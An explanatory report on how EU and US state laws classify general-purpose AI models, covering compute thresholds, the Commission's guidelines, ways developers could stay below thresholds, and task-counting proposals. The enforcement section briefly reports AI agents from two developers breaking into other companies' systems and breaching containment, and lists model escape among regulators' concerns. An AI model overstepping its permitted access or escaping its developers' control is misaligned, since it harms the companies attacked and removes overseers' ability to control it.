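# Measuring how general an AI model is for the purpose of classifying it

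## What regulators mean by a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of work. The same model can translate a contract, write a computer program, explain blood test results and draft a poem. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the usual examples. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws that place duties on the developers of such models. Each law uses generality as one of the criteria for deciding which models it covers, but none specifies how to measure generality.

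Generality here means the range of tasks a model can do, and capability means how demanding a task of a given kind it can complete. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is very capable but has almost no generality, while a mediocre chatbot is very general but not very capable. Legal texts often conflate the two, which causes much of the difficulty in classifying models.

### Parameters, compute, fine-tuning and benchmarks

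A model of this kind is essentially a very large formula. Training adjusts numbers in the formula called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. During training, the developer's software gives the model fragments of text (tokens), compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is already in it. Engineers call this self-supervision, and it lets them train models on a large part of the internet.

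Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models of the common design, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text comes out at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model with more text can reach the same total, so a ranking by parameters and a ranking by compute need not agree.

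After this long first stage, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions or does a particular job better. Fine-tuning normally takes far less compute than the first stage, and an outside company with access to the parameters can do it too. Researchers compare the finished models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

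### Why product rules miss these models

European product law regulates products according to what they are for, and most of the EU's AI Act of 2024 does the same. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that the Act sorts AI systems into levels of risk by specific use. Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan is high-risk and carries strict duties. The key legal term is "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

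A large language model fits badly into such a scheme. A recruitment firm can build a CV-sorter on top of it even if its developer never had recruitment in mind. The firm is then responsible for a system whose most important part it did not train and mostly cannot inspect. The developer knows the training data and has run the tests, but has not named a use that would determine the model's level of risk.

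So the EU AI Act has a second set of rules, which apply to the model itself because of what it can do. Recital 97, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, distinguishes models from AI systems. A model is a component, and it becomes an AI system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

### The European definition

Under Article 3(63), an AI model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Those two phrases carry the weight. The rest of the definition settles side issues:

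- Training on a large amount of data with self-supervision is an example of how such a model comes about, and not a condition. Recital 97 mentions unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well.
- The route to market makes no difference. A developer may offer the model as a download, as a physical copy, in a software library or through an API, a connection over which other programs send it requests.
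- Other companies must be able to build the model into a variety of "downstream systems or applications".
- Models still in research, development or prototyping, before any release, fall outside. Recital 97 also spares a company that uses its own model purely internally, so long as that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

The Act leaves the most important words in its definition open. It sets no threshold for "significant" and no rule for where one "distinct" task ends and the next begins, so translating from French and translating from Finnish might be one task or two. It also doesn't specify how capable a model must be to perform tasks "competently". It is unclear whether "significant generality" adds anything to "a wide range of distinct tasks". Recital 97 lists both as key characteristics, which suggests they are separate, but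 neither the recital nor the article describes a model that would have one without the other. Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the German network regulator, shortens the definition to models that "can be deployed for various purposes", which is easier to understand but no easier to apply. The definition met heavy criticism as soon as the final text appeared, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

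The EU AI Act's *Recital 98* uses a model's size as a proxy for its generality. A model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as showing significant generality. The wording leaves room for other measures, since generality "could, inter alia, also" depend on the parameter count. The Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models as the typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video and so suit many tasks. Recitals guide how a law is read but impose no duties of their own. In a Q&A on the Act, the European Commission promised more clarity on what counts as a general-purpose model and pointed to a research project at the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. The Commission's later guidelines adopted a rule of thumb based on 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability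 to generate certain kinds of content.

The EU first amended the Act in July 2026, through a law that took effect on the 27th, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The definition of a general-purpose model did not change. Of the definitions in Article 3, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrites only "safety component", and it adds two for small and mid-sized companies. If anything, the amendment widened the difference between the rules for systems and the rules for general-purpose models. Its seventh recital ties a system's "safety function" to the purpose the provider chooses, though its articles also cover systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The test for general-purpose models still depends on what they can do.

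### What follows from each label

Once a model counts as general-purpose, its provider has four duties under Article 53 of the Act. It must keep technical documentation of the model and its testing, and show it to the authorities on request. It must give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

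Safety is only one purpose of these duties. The information for downstream companies lets the recruitment firm from the earlier example meet its own obligations, and the copyright policy and the training summary mainly help authors, publishers and other rights holders. A test that decides which developers have these duties therefore has to identify models that many others build on and that were trained on other people's work, but it does not have to track danger very closely.

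A further label, "systemic risk", concerns danger. According to the European Commission's summary, providers of models with this label must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Article 55, in the EU AI Act's *General-purpose AI models* chapter, lets them rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. A model gets the label if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard is meant to change as those models do. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

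Only a general-purpose model can be classified as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A specialised model that could do serious harm in a single field is never tested for systemic risk, because it does not count as general-purpose. How the authorities measure generality therefore also determines which models they can examine for danger under these rules.

For designations, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. It is the closest thing in the Act to a list of ways to measure a model:

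- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, down to specific types such as biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how adaptable it is to new and distinct tasks, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
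- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not say how to weigh its criteria, which can conflict. For example, a small model may do many tasks without further training, while a huge one trained on protein sequences may do few. The criteria also apply only to the systemic-risk label. The Act has no comparable list for the basic general-purpose label, which depends on generality itself.

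### Three American definitions

California, New York and Illinois all regulate "frontier models", and their definitions are nearly identical. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), came first, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a kind of "foundation model", meaning a model that is trained on "a broad data set", "designed for generality of output", and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same three criteria, as does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the state's governor signed in July 2026.

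A foundation model counts as a frontier model only if training it also took more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the European one for systemic risk and the same as the one in a US executive order that the federal government has since rescinded, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

The European definition in Article 3(63) refers to the generality that a model "displays", whereas the American state laws refer to what its developer "designed" it for, which reintroduces something like intended purpose. This difference could matter. A company could hardly claim that it designed a popular chatbot for narrow output, but a developer might credibly make that claim about a very large model for chemistry or biology, even if the model turned out to have a wider range than planned.

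So far, the wording on generality has made little practical difference, because the compute threshold seems to determine nearly all of which models are covered. New York's law offers something close to a natural experiment, because its original form did not mention generality. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes that version as covering any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model that a developer derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. The amendment of March 2026 added the foundation-model wording and dropped the cost and distillation tests. If generality affected coverage much, adding it should have excluded some models, but it is hard to think of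 one. The models that observers place above 10^26 operations are large language models and similar models that also handle images and sound, all of which meet any reading of "generality of output". Dropping the distillation test probably changed coverage more, since a distilled model can keep much of the original model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

California's process for keeping its law current supports the same conclusion. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list omits "foundation model", the definition that contains the language about generality. The legislature evidently expected, with reason, that the compute threshold would become outdated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on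 Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The meaning of "general" matters more in Europe, because the threshold of a billion parameters is low and many specialised models exceed it. Around that threshold, models of equal size can differ greatly in what they can do, so a provider who disputes the general-purpose label needs some way to show that its model is narrow.

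### Four kinds of measure

The indicators in these laws, and the ones that researchers have proposed since, fall into four families.

| Family | What the evaluator records | Legal wording that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Parameters, training data or training compute | The billion parameters of recital 98; the 10^25 and 10^26 lines |
| Task breadth | How many different tasks the model does to a set standard | "a wide range of distinct tasks" |
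| Transfer | How well the model does on tasks unlike those in its training, with little or no new experience | Annex XIII on adaptability to new, distinct tasks |
| Adaptation cost | The examples, compute or money needed to bring the model up to a set standard on a new task | "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |

A model can score high on one measure of generality and low on another. A small model trained on 5,000 separate office tasks would score low on size and high on breadth, but might fail at the first task outside the 5,000. A large model that has completed only its first stage of training may do few tasks reliably when a user asks, yet need only a few hundred examples to learn almost any of them. It would look narrow on a test of breadth and very general on a test of how much further training it needs to learn a task. The statutes do not settle which of these two models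 is more general, and "adaptable" in the American laws could refer either to transfer, meaning performance on tasks outside the training set, or to the amount of further training needed.

Any of these measures, once it decides legal duties, has to face three questions.

1. Who could move the result? Most benchmarks grew up as contests in which developers want high scores. Classification turns the incentive around, because a low score may spare a company paperwork, cost and scrutiny. A developer might stop training just short of a compute line, or fine-tune a model to refuse tasks that it could do. California's annual review must take account of this: the Department of Technology is to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify and that are simple to apply.

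2. How fast does it go out of date? Better training methods let developers get the same performance from less compute, and a benchmark stops separating models once most of them score near the top. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend its thresholds when technological change requires it, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 111* gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so.

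3. Does it pick out the models whose risks regulators care about? The three states worry about expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, about cyberattacks and serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and about models that escape their developers' control. Recital 111 calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors of generality", of capabilities and of systemic risk, as though one instrument could serve all three. California's legislature was less sure. Its findings include a warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

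A measure that does well on one of these questions can do badly on another, often because of timing. California's review must also consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them. A developer can plan its compute in advance but can test what a model does only once the model exists. Recital 111 says the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release, when people have started to use it.

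## The European test based on model size and training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the EU's official test for whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025 and adopted them on 19 November. Some later paragraphs have different numbers in the adopted version, but the test is in paragraph 17 and its exceptions are in paragraph 20. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

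Under the Commission's "indicative criterion" in paragraph 17, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Language includes speech and writing, and writing includes computer code.

### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations

Recital 98 gave the Commission a starting point but not a usable threshold, because it doesn't specify how much data a billion-parameter model must be trained on. Such a model might have been trained on ten billion tokens or ten trillion.

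The Commission combined the two quantities into one, training compute, which providers can estimate fairly easily. It set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP, based on how much compute developers typically use to train a model of about a billion parameters on a lot of data.

The Commission considered listing the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do, but judged this infeasible because the models and their uses vary so much. It also wanted conditions that are "simple to check", since many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them. Larger models tend to score higher across many benchmarks at once, so compute is some evidence of generality. Still, the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and the most suitable approach only "at present". In a footnote, it says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

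The Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, had been blunter in the draft it put out for comment in April 2025. That draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, described benchmarks as "still too immature" to support reliable criteria. At least one respondent agreed with using compute for now. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that the volume of training data reveals little unless its quality is also known, and that providers must track compute anyway to report energy use. It also calls for a capabilities-based alternative to the compute thresholds, but concedes that benchmarks saturate and get replaced too quickly to give legal certainty on their own.

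The condition about language and images gets less attention than the numerical threshold, but it may do more to separate general models from narrow ones. The Commission argues that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many different kinds of visual content.

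Recommender systems show why a compute threshold needs this second condition. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that predicts what a user will do next on a large internet platform. It is 1,500 times the size given in recital 98, and its training compute reached the scale of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It learns from sequences of user actions, much as a language model learns from sequences of words. It resembles a general-purpose model in size, compute and arguably training method, but it only ranks and suggests content. The Commission's criterion excludes it only because it doesn't generate language, images or video. The same condition excludes models that generate protein sequences, however large they are.

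### Counting the operations

An annex to the guidelines offers providers two ways to estimate training compute. The first works from the design of the model. For a language model of the common type, it is the engineers' usual estimate from parameters (P) and tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter for each token of training. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

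The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and L is the number of seconds they ran. H is one chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second, and U is the average share of that maximum the chips reached. U is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data.

The two methods should roughly agree, and they did in the one case where the AI Office tried both. For a model in its draft with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, the design-based formula gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP. The hardware-based formula gave 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, based on 35,000 GPU-hours, a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 56% utilisation.

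To justify its threshold, the European Commission examined eight widely used models with approximately one billion parameters each, but did not name them. All are language models except the one labelled B, which generates images.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Compute (FLOP) | At least a billion parameters? | Above 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 0.75 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
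| B | 1 billion | 200,000 GPU-hours | about 1 × 10^23 | Yes | Borderline |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
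| H | 1 billion | 370,000 GPU-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

Model A in the table has more than six times as many parameters as model C, so it passes the size test in recital 98 and model C fails it. But model C used more training compute, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission's criterion was supposed to put recital 98 into practice, yet it gives the opposite result for these two of the Commission's own eight examples.

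The test also seems to miss Model A, whose description matches Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Abdin and colleagues (2024) wrote in the *Phi-3 Technical Report* that its overall performance rivalled that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. If Phi-3-mini doesn't show significant generality, it is hard to see why the first ChatGPT would have.

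Much larger models can also fall below the compute threshold. Training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens would take 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That model would have 25 times the number of parameters given in recital 98, and 600 billion tokens is a large amount of text.

The estimates can be imprecise. For Model B, the annex takes the GPU-hours from the model's documentation but has to assume the utilisation. The AI Office assumed 56% in April and arrived at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while the Commission assumed 50% in July and arrived at about 10^23. If the assumed utilisation were below roughly 46%, the estimate for the same training would fall below the threshold.

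Compute is also a poor measure of how much data a model has learned from. Model G's training set contained only 61 billion tokens, and its developer trained on them 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion. Under the formula, the last pass over a text adds as much compute as the first, although the model presumably learned far less from it. A provider could therefore meet the compute criterion with a fairly small collection of text on a single subject, which would lack the breadth intended in recital 98.

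### Exceptions that depend on tasks

Paragraph 20 lets the Commission make exceptions to the criterion. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, while a model that fails it is general-purpose if it exceptionally has both qualities. In the April draft, the compute threshold created a presumption that stood unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The final text has no such presumption, and the Commission says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

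The guidelines then give one example of a model in scope and nine out of scope. The model in scope is easy to classify because it was trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources. The first model out of scope is also easy to classify because it is a language model with a narrow range of abilities, trained with only 10^22 FLOP. The other eight are specialised models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP.

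| Specialised model (10^24 FLOP) | Result under the criterion | Result if the model does only a narrow set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Generating speech from text | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Increasing image resolution | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Filling in missing parts of images | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
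| Generating music from text, including lyrics | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Generating sound effects, with poor speech | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Playing chess or video games | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |

The Commission overrides the criterion's answer in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the chess and weather models, the criterion gives the right result because of the kind of output they produce. All eight models were trained with ten times the threshold amount of compute, so compute does not help distinguish them from a general-purpose model.

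The overrides are also conditional. The Commission says that a transcription model is not general-purpose if it can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks, and the provider has to find out whether that is so. The music model, for example, can sing lyrics, which the Commission counts as generating speech. It may also be able to read a poem aloud, narrate a story or produce a radio advertisement. Its provider would have to test these abilities, decide how well counts as "competently", and decide whether composing, singing and narrating are three tasks or one. The Commission had tried to avoid this judgement when it rejected a list of tasks.

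The Commission makes a similar judgement about the sound-effects model. The model can produce speech, but the speech isn't consistent over even a brief conversation, so the Commission doesn't treat it as evidence of wider ability. That seems sensible, but the Commission doesn't quantify how consistent the speech would have to be. The two image-editing examples are also odd, because paragraph 17 refers to models that generate images from text, while a model that sharpens photographs takes a photograph as its input. The Commission applies the criterion to it anyway and then uses the exception to exclude it.

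The treatment of code shows that the boundaries of the general-purpose category are unsettled. In April, the AI Office suggested that a model trained only on code with 10^23 FLOP might not count as general-purpose, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The July text drops this example and states that text includes code, but the Commission didn't explain the change. A code model might build a website, analyse a hospital's records and find a security flaw in a bank's software, and people could describe this work as coding or as three different jobs.

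One example in the April draft also hinted at how a provider might prove breadth. A model trained only on speech did not meet the draft's criterion, but the AI Office would still have classified it as general-purpose because benchmarks showed that it could do a similar range of tasks to text models at a similar level. The draft relied on benchmarks in this single case even though it described them as too immature for a general rule. The final version includes speech in the criterion and omits the example.

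The criterion is still useful for an ordinary language model trained on text from across the internet with 10^24 FLOP, because nobody needs to draw up a list of tasks to classify it. Such models probably make up most of the market that the Commission cares about. Specialised models still need a list of tasks, and their providers are the ones who have real doubts about whether the rules apply.

### Ways to move the count

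A developer can most easily stay under the threshold by training a little less. If model C's developer had stopped at 27 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, training compute would have been 0.97 × 10^23 FLOP. By that point the model had seen 45,000 tokens per parameter and had probably learned most of what it was going to learn.

A provider can also report a figure below the threshold when the true figure is above it. The Commission accepts any estimation method if the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported 0.95 × 10^23 FLOP can therefore cover a true value of 1.2 × 10^23. Model C, at just under 1.3 × 10^23, would fall within the margin of a reported 0.998 × 10^23. The April draft accepted only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The wider margin is reasonable because developers may need to estimate compute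 before training has finished. It also doesn't permit deliberate underreporting, because providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. But if those assumptions include a guess at chip utilisation, an opportunistic developer's documents could look very similar to an honest one's.

The design-based formula has its own weakness for small models because it leaves out the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the passages used in training. The Commission allows the omission for "large" models, defined as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Any billion-parameter model meets that condition, even with passages of a million tokens. This appears to be a mistake, because *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and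 colleagues, 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, applies the condition to the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. Small models often have widths of only one or two thousand. For a width of 1,000 and passages of 4,000 tokens, attention adds about a third to the count, enough to raise a model's total from 0.95 × 10^23 to almost 1.3 × 10^23.

Distillation is probably the largest loophole. A company can train a large model, use it to teach a small one, and leave the large model's training compute out of the small one's total. Suppose the large model took 10^25 FLOP, and the small one has 2 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens. The small model's total is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the threshold, although the model may owe much of its ability to the large one. The Commission generally tells providers to include all compute that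 contributed to a model's capabilities, but it lists the training of "parent" models among the things they need not count, and gives no reason. This has confused lawyers, and Technology's Legal Edge says the guidelines count the original model's compute toward distilled versions, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption in the annex.

The treatment of synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, depends on which threshold is at stake. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a provider must include the compute that went into generating such data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If the provider generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, it has to count all 100. For the general-purpose threshold, the annex counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, and generating text doesn't do that. A developer could apparently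 spend far more on writing the training data than on training and still report only the training. (A separate one-third rule covers companies that modify someone else's model.)

For mixture-of-experts models, the result of the formula depends on which parameters are counted, because a routing component sends each token through only a few of the model's many blocks of parameters. For example, suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token, and is trained on 5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3 × 10^22 FLOP with active parameters and 3 × 10^23 with total parameters, so the choice determines how the model is classified. The April draft defined P as the active parameters. The July version defines it as the total but restricts the formula to some "dense" models, in which every parameter is active anyway. Developers of mixture-of-experts models must instead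 use the annex's general method, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. This method also gives the lower figure, which is correct for compute but puts a model with ten times the parameter count given in recital 98 well below the threshold.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its compute total by training with less precise arithmetic.

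How much this matters in practice is uncertain. A company training at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP cannot use a 30% margin to get below 10^23. The duties attached to the basic label are moderate, and open-source providers are exempt from some of them. Paragraph 20 also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it is unusually broad. But that paragraph is written for exceptional cases, and if distillation makes broad small models common, the Commission will be relying on it for ordinary ones.

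That would weaken the test by its own standards, since the basic label mainly serves downstream companies and rights holders. A small model that runs cheaply on a phone or a company's own server may well attract many downstream companies, and both groups' concerns remain even if the model was trained with little compute.

### A threshold under pressure from both sides

The threshold rose tenfold before it took effect. In April 2025, the AI Office proposed 10^22 FLOP based on four reference models, whose training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23. The Commission then removed the models below or around 10^22, explaining that non-commercial groups such as universities had trained them purely for research and that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. It added several newer models with far more training data, and the threshold rose to 10^23. The model with 1.1 billion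 parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which the AI Office had used to demonstrate both formulas, was above the threshold in April and below it in July. The increase over those three months came mainly from a different choice of reference models, not from an advance in technology.

More efficient training will also create pressure to change the threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At the central rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months. Performance that required 10^23 FLOP when the Commission published its guidelines would then require only 10^22, the threshold it had just abandoned, by about October 2027.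 Across the confidence interval, the same reduction would take between about a year and a half and almost four years.

Those figures may not fully apply to small models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from the same period separately and found that much of the gain depends on scale, so small models have progressed far more slowly than the overall rate. If they are right, the 10^23 threshold might become outdated more slowly than the 10^25 threshold. Neither estimate captures distillation well, since both concern how efficiently a model learns from data, not how much it can gain from a larger model.

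The Commission set the threshold at the compute that developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model. That figure has been rising because developers train small models on more and more text, so repeating the exercise with newer models would probably produce a higher threshold. But more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover models with a certain range of abilities. Recital 98 ties generality to size, while Article 3(63) ties it to what a model can do, so a threshold that tracks one will match the other less closely as training changes.

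The Commission has promised to review the guidelines whenever technology, the market or experience with enforcement makes it necessary. It has not committed to a schedule, unlike California, whose law requires an annual review.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm also notes that the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the Commission's enforcement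 powers.

The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve. The AI Office soon used those powers, however, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked themselves whether they meet the criteria for the general-purpose and systemic-risk labels. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the AI sector, a preliminary step before any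 formal investigation.

The most prominent cases so far concern safety. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, the AI Office asked both developers about every instance in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. A panel of independent experts contributed questions, according to *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a European Commission notice of 25 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to these incidents. However, nobody seriously doubts that the two companies' main models are general-purpose.

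As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have publicly contested the classification of its model as general-purpose. This is only weak evidence that the criterion works. The guidelines set out a procedure for contesting the systemic-risk label, but their section on the basic label has none because providers classify their own models. A company that considers its music or transcription model too narrow to count as general-purpose can decide not to file the paperwork, and no dispute arises unless the AI Office asks or someone complains. Companies that build on other firms' models now have a dedicated channel for such complaints, which the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

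## Counting the distinct tasks a model can do

Before the Commission settled on training compute, several researchers had suggested reading the definition more literally, by listing tasks and counting how many a system can do. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) assessed this idea in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act.

The draft Act at the time covered systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation, speech recognition and pattern detection. Uuk and colleagues thought this wording might even include linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Companies also struggled to apply it. In a 2022 survey of EU start-ups that the paper cites, 45% said their systems were general-purpose and 13% were not sure. Most of the rival definitions referred to a system's various tasks or purposes, and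 Uuk and colleagues adopted "distinct tasks" as the common term. Article 3(63) of the final Act uses the same phrase.

The paper compares four approaches:

- Quantity: how many distinct tasks the system could in principle do.
- Performance: how well it does them in practice.
- Adaptability: how easily it learns new ones, for instance from a few examples.
- Emergence: whether larger versions of the system have abilities that smaller versions lacked.

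Uuk and colleagues wanted a test that is practical (easy to apply and not burdensome), flexible (usable for language, images, speech and robotics) and future-proof. They found weaknesses in all four approaches. They suggested agreeing on a threshold for each and treating a system as general-purpose if it passes any one of them, although they thought the approaches worked best together. Under this rule, one poorly chosen threshold would be enough to classify a narrow system as general-purpose.

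Moës (2022) made the most concrete proposal for counting tasks. Moës preferred to require a minimum score on a standardised EU test of generality, run by a European Benchmarking Institute. Neither the test nor the institute existed, so Moës suggested an official EU list of tasks as a temporary substitute. A system would be general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it doing a broad range of the listed tasks, for example at least ten, without substantial modification.

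### When two tasks are distinct

Since the EU had no such list, Uuk and colleagues looked at existing ones. Two came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which then had roughly 19,500 task statements and about 300 broader "intermediate work activities". Another was BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tests for language models, such as finding the legal moves in a chess position. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, sorts AI tasks into broad fields such as language, speech and computer vision.

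These lists divide up tasks very differently. O*NET counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. In the AI Index, a text-only chatbot and a spell-checker both fall under just one main heading, language. BIG-bench has finer divisions than the AI Index but covers only language models, so an image generator would score zero on it however varied its pictures were.

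Suppose a company builds a model that only translates speech and text. It can look up terminology and revise its drafts, but it can't answer a question or write a letter. O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* lists 17 tasks. The model could plausibly do about 12 of them, including interpreting speech, rewriting documents in another language, checking technical terms and adapting a text to a pupil's reading level. The other five include guiding tourists, training other translators and agreeing fees. With 12 tasks, the model passes Moës's threshold and counts as general-purpose. A version without speech would lose two tasks and still reach ten.

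O*NET also groups its task statements into larger units. The current release links the statements to 2,087 "detailed work activities", each of which belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, according to the National Center for O*NET Development's *Data Dictionary* (2026). The reference page *Translate information for others* shows that six of the translation model's 12 tasks fall under a single detailed activity. The remaining six fall under a few others, such as compiling technical documentation.

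| Level of the O*NET list | Entries | What the translation model can do | Result with a threshold of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 18,796 | About 12 | General-purpose |
| Detailed work activities | 2,087 | Roughly three to six | Not general-purpose |
| Intermediate work activities | 332 | No more than at the detailed level | Not general-purpose |

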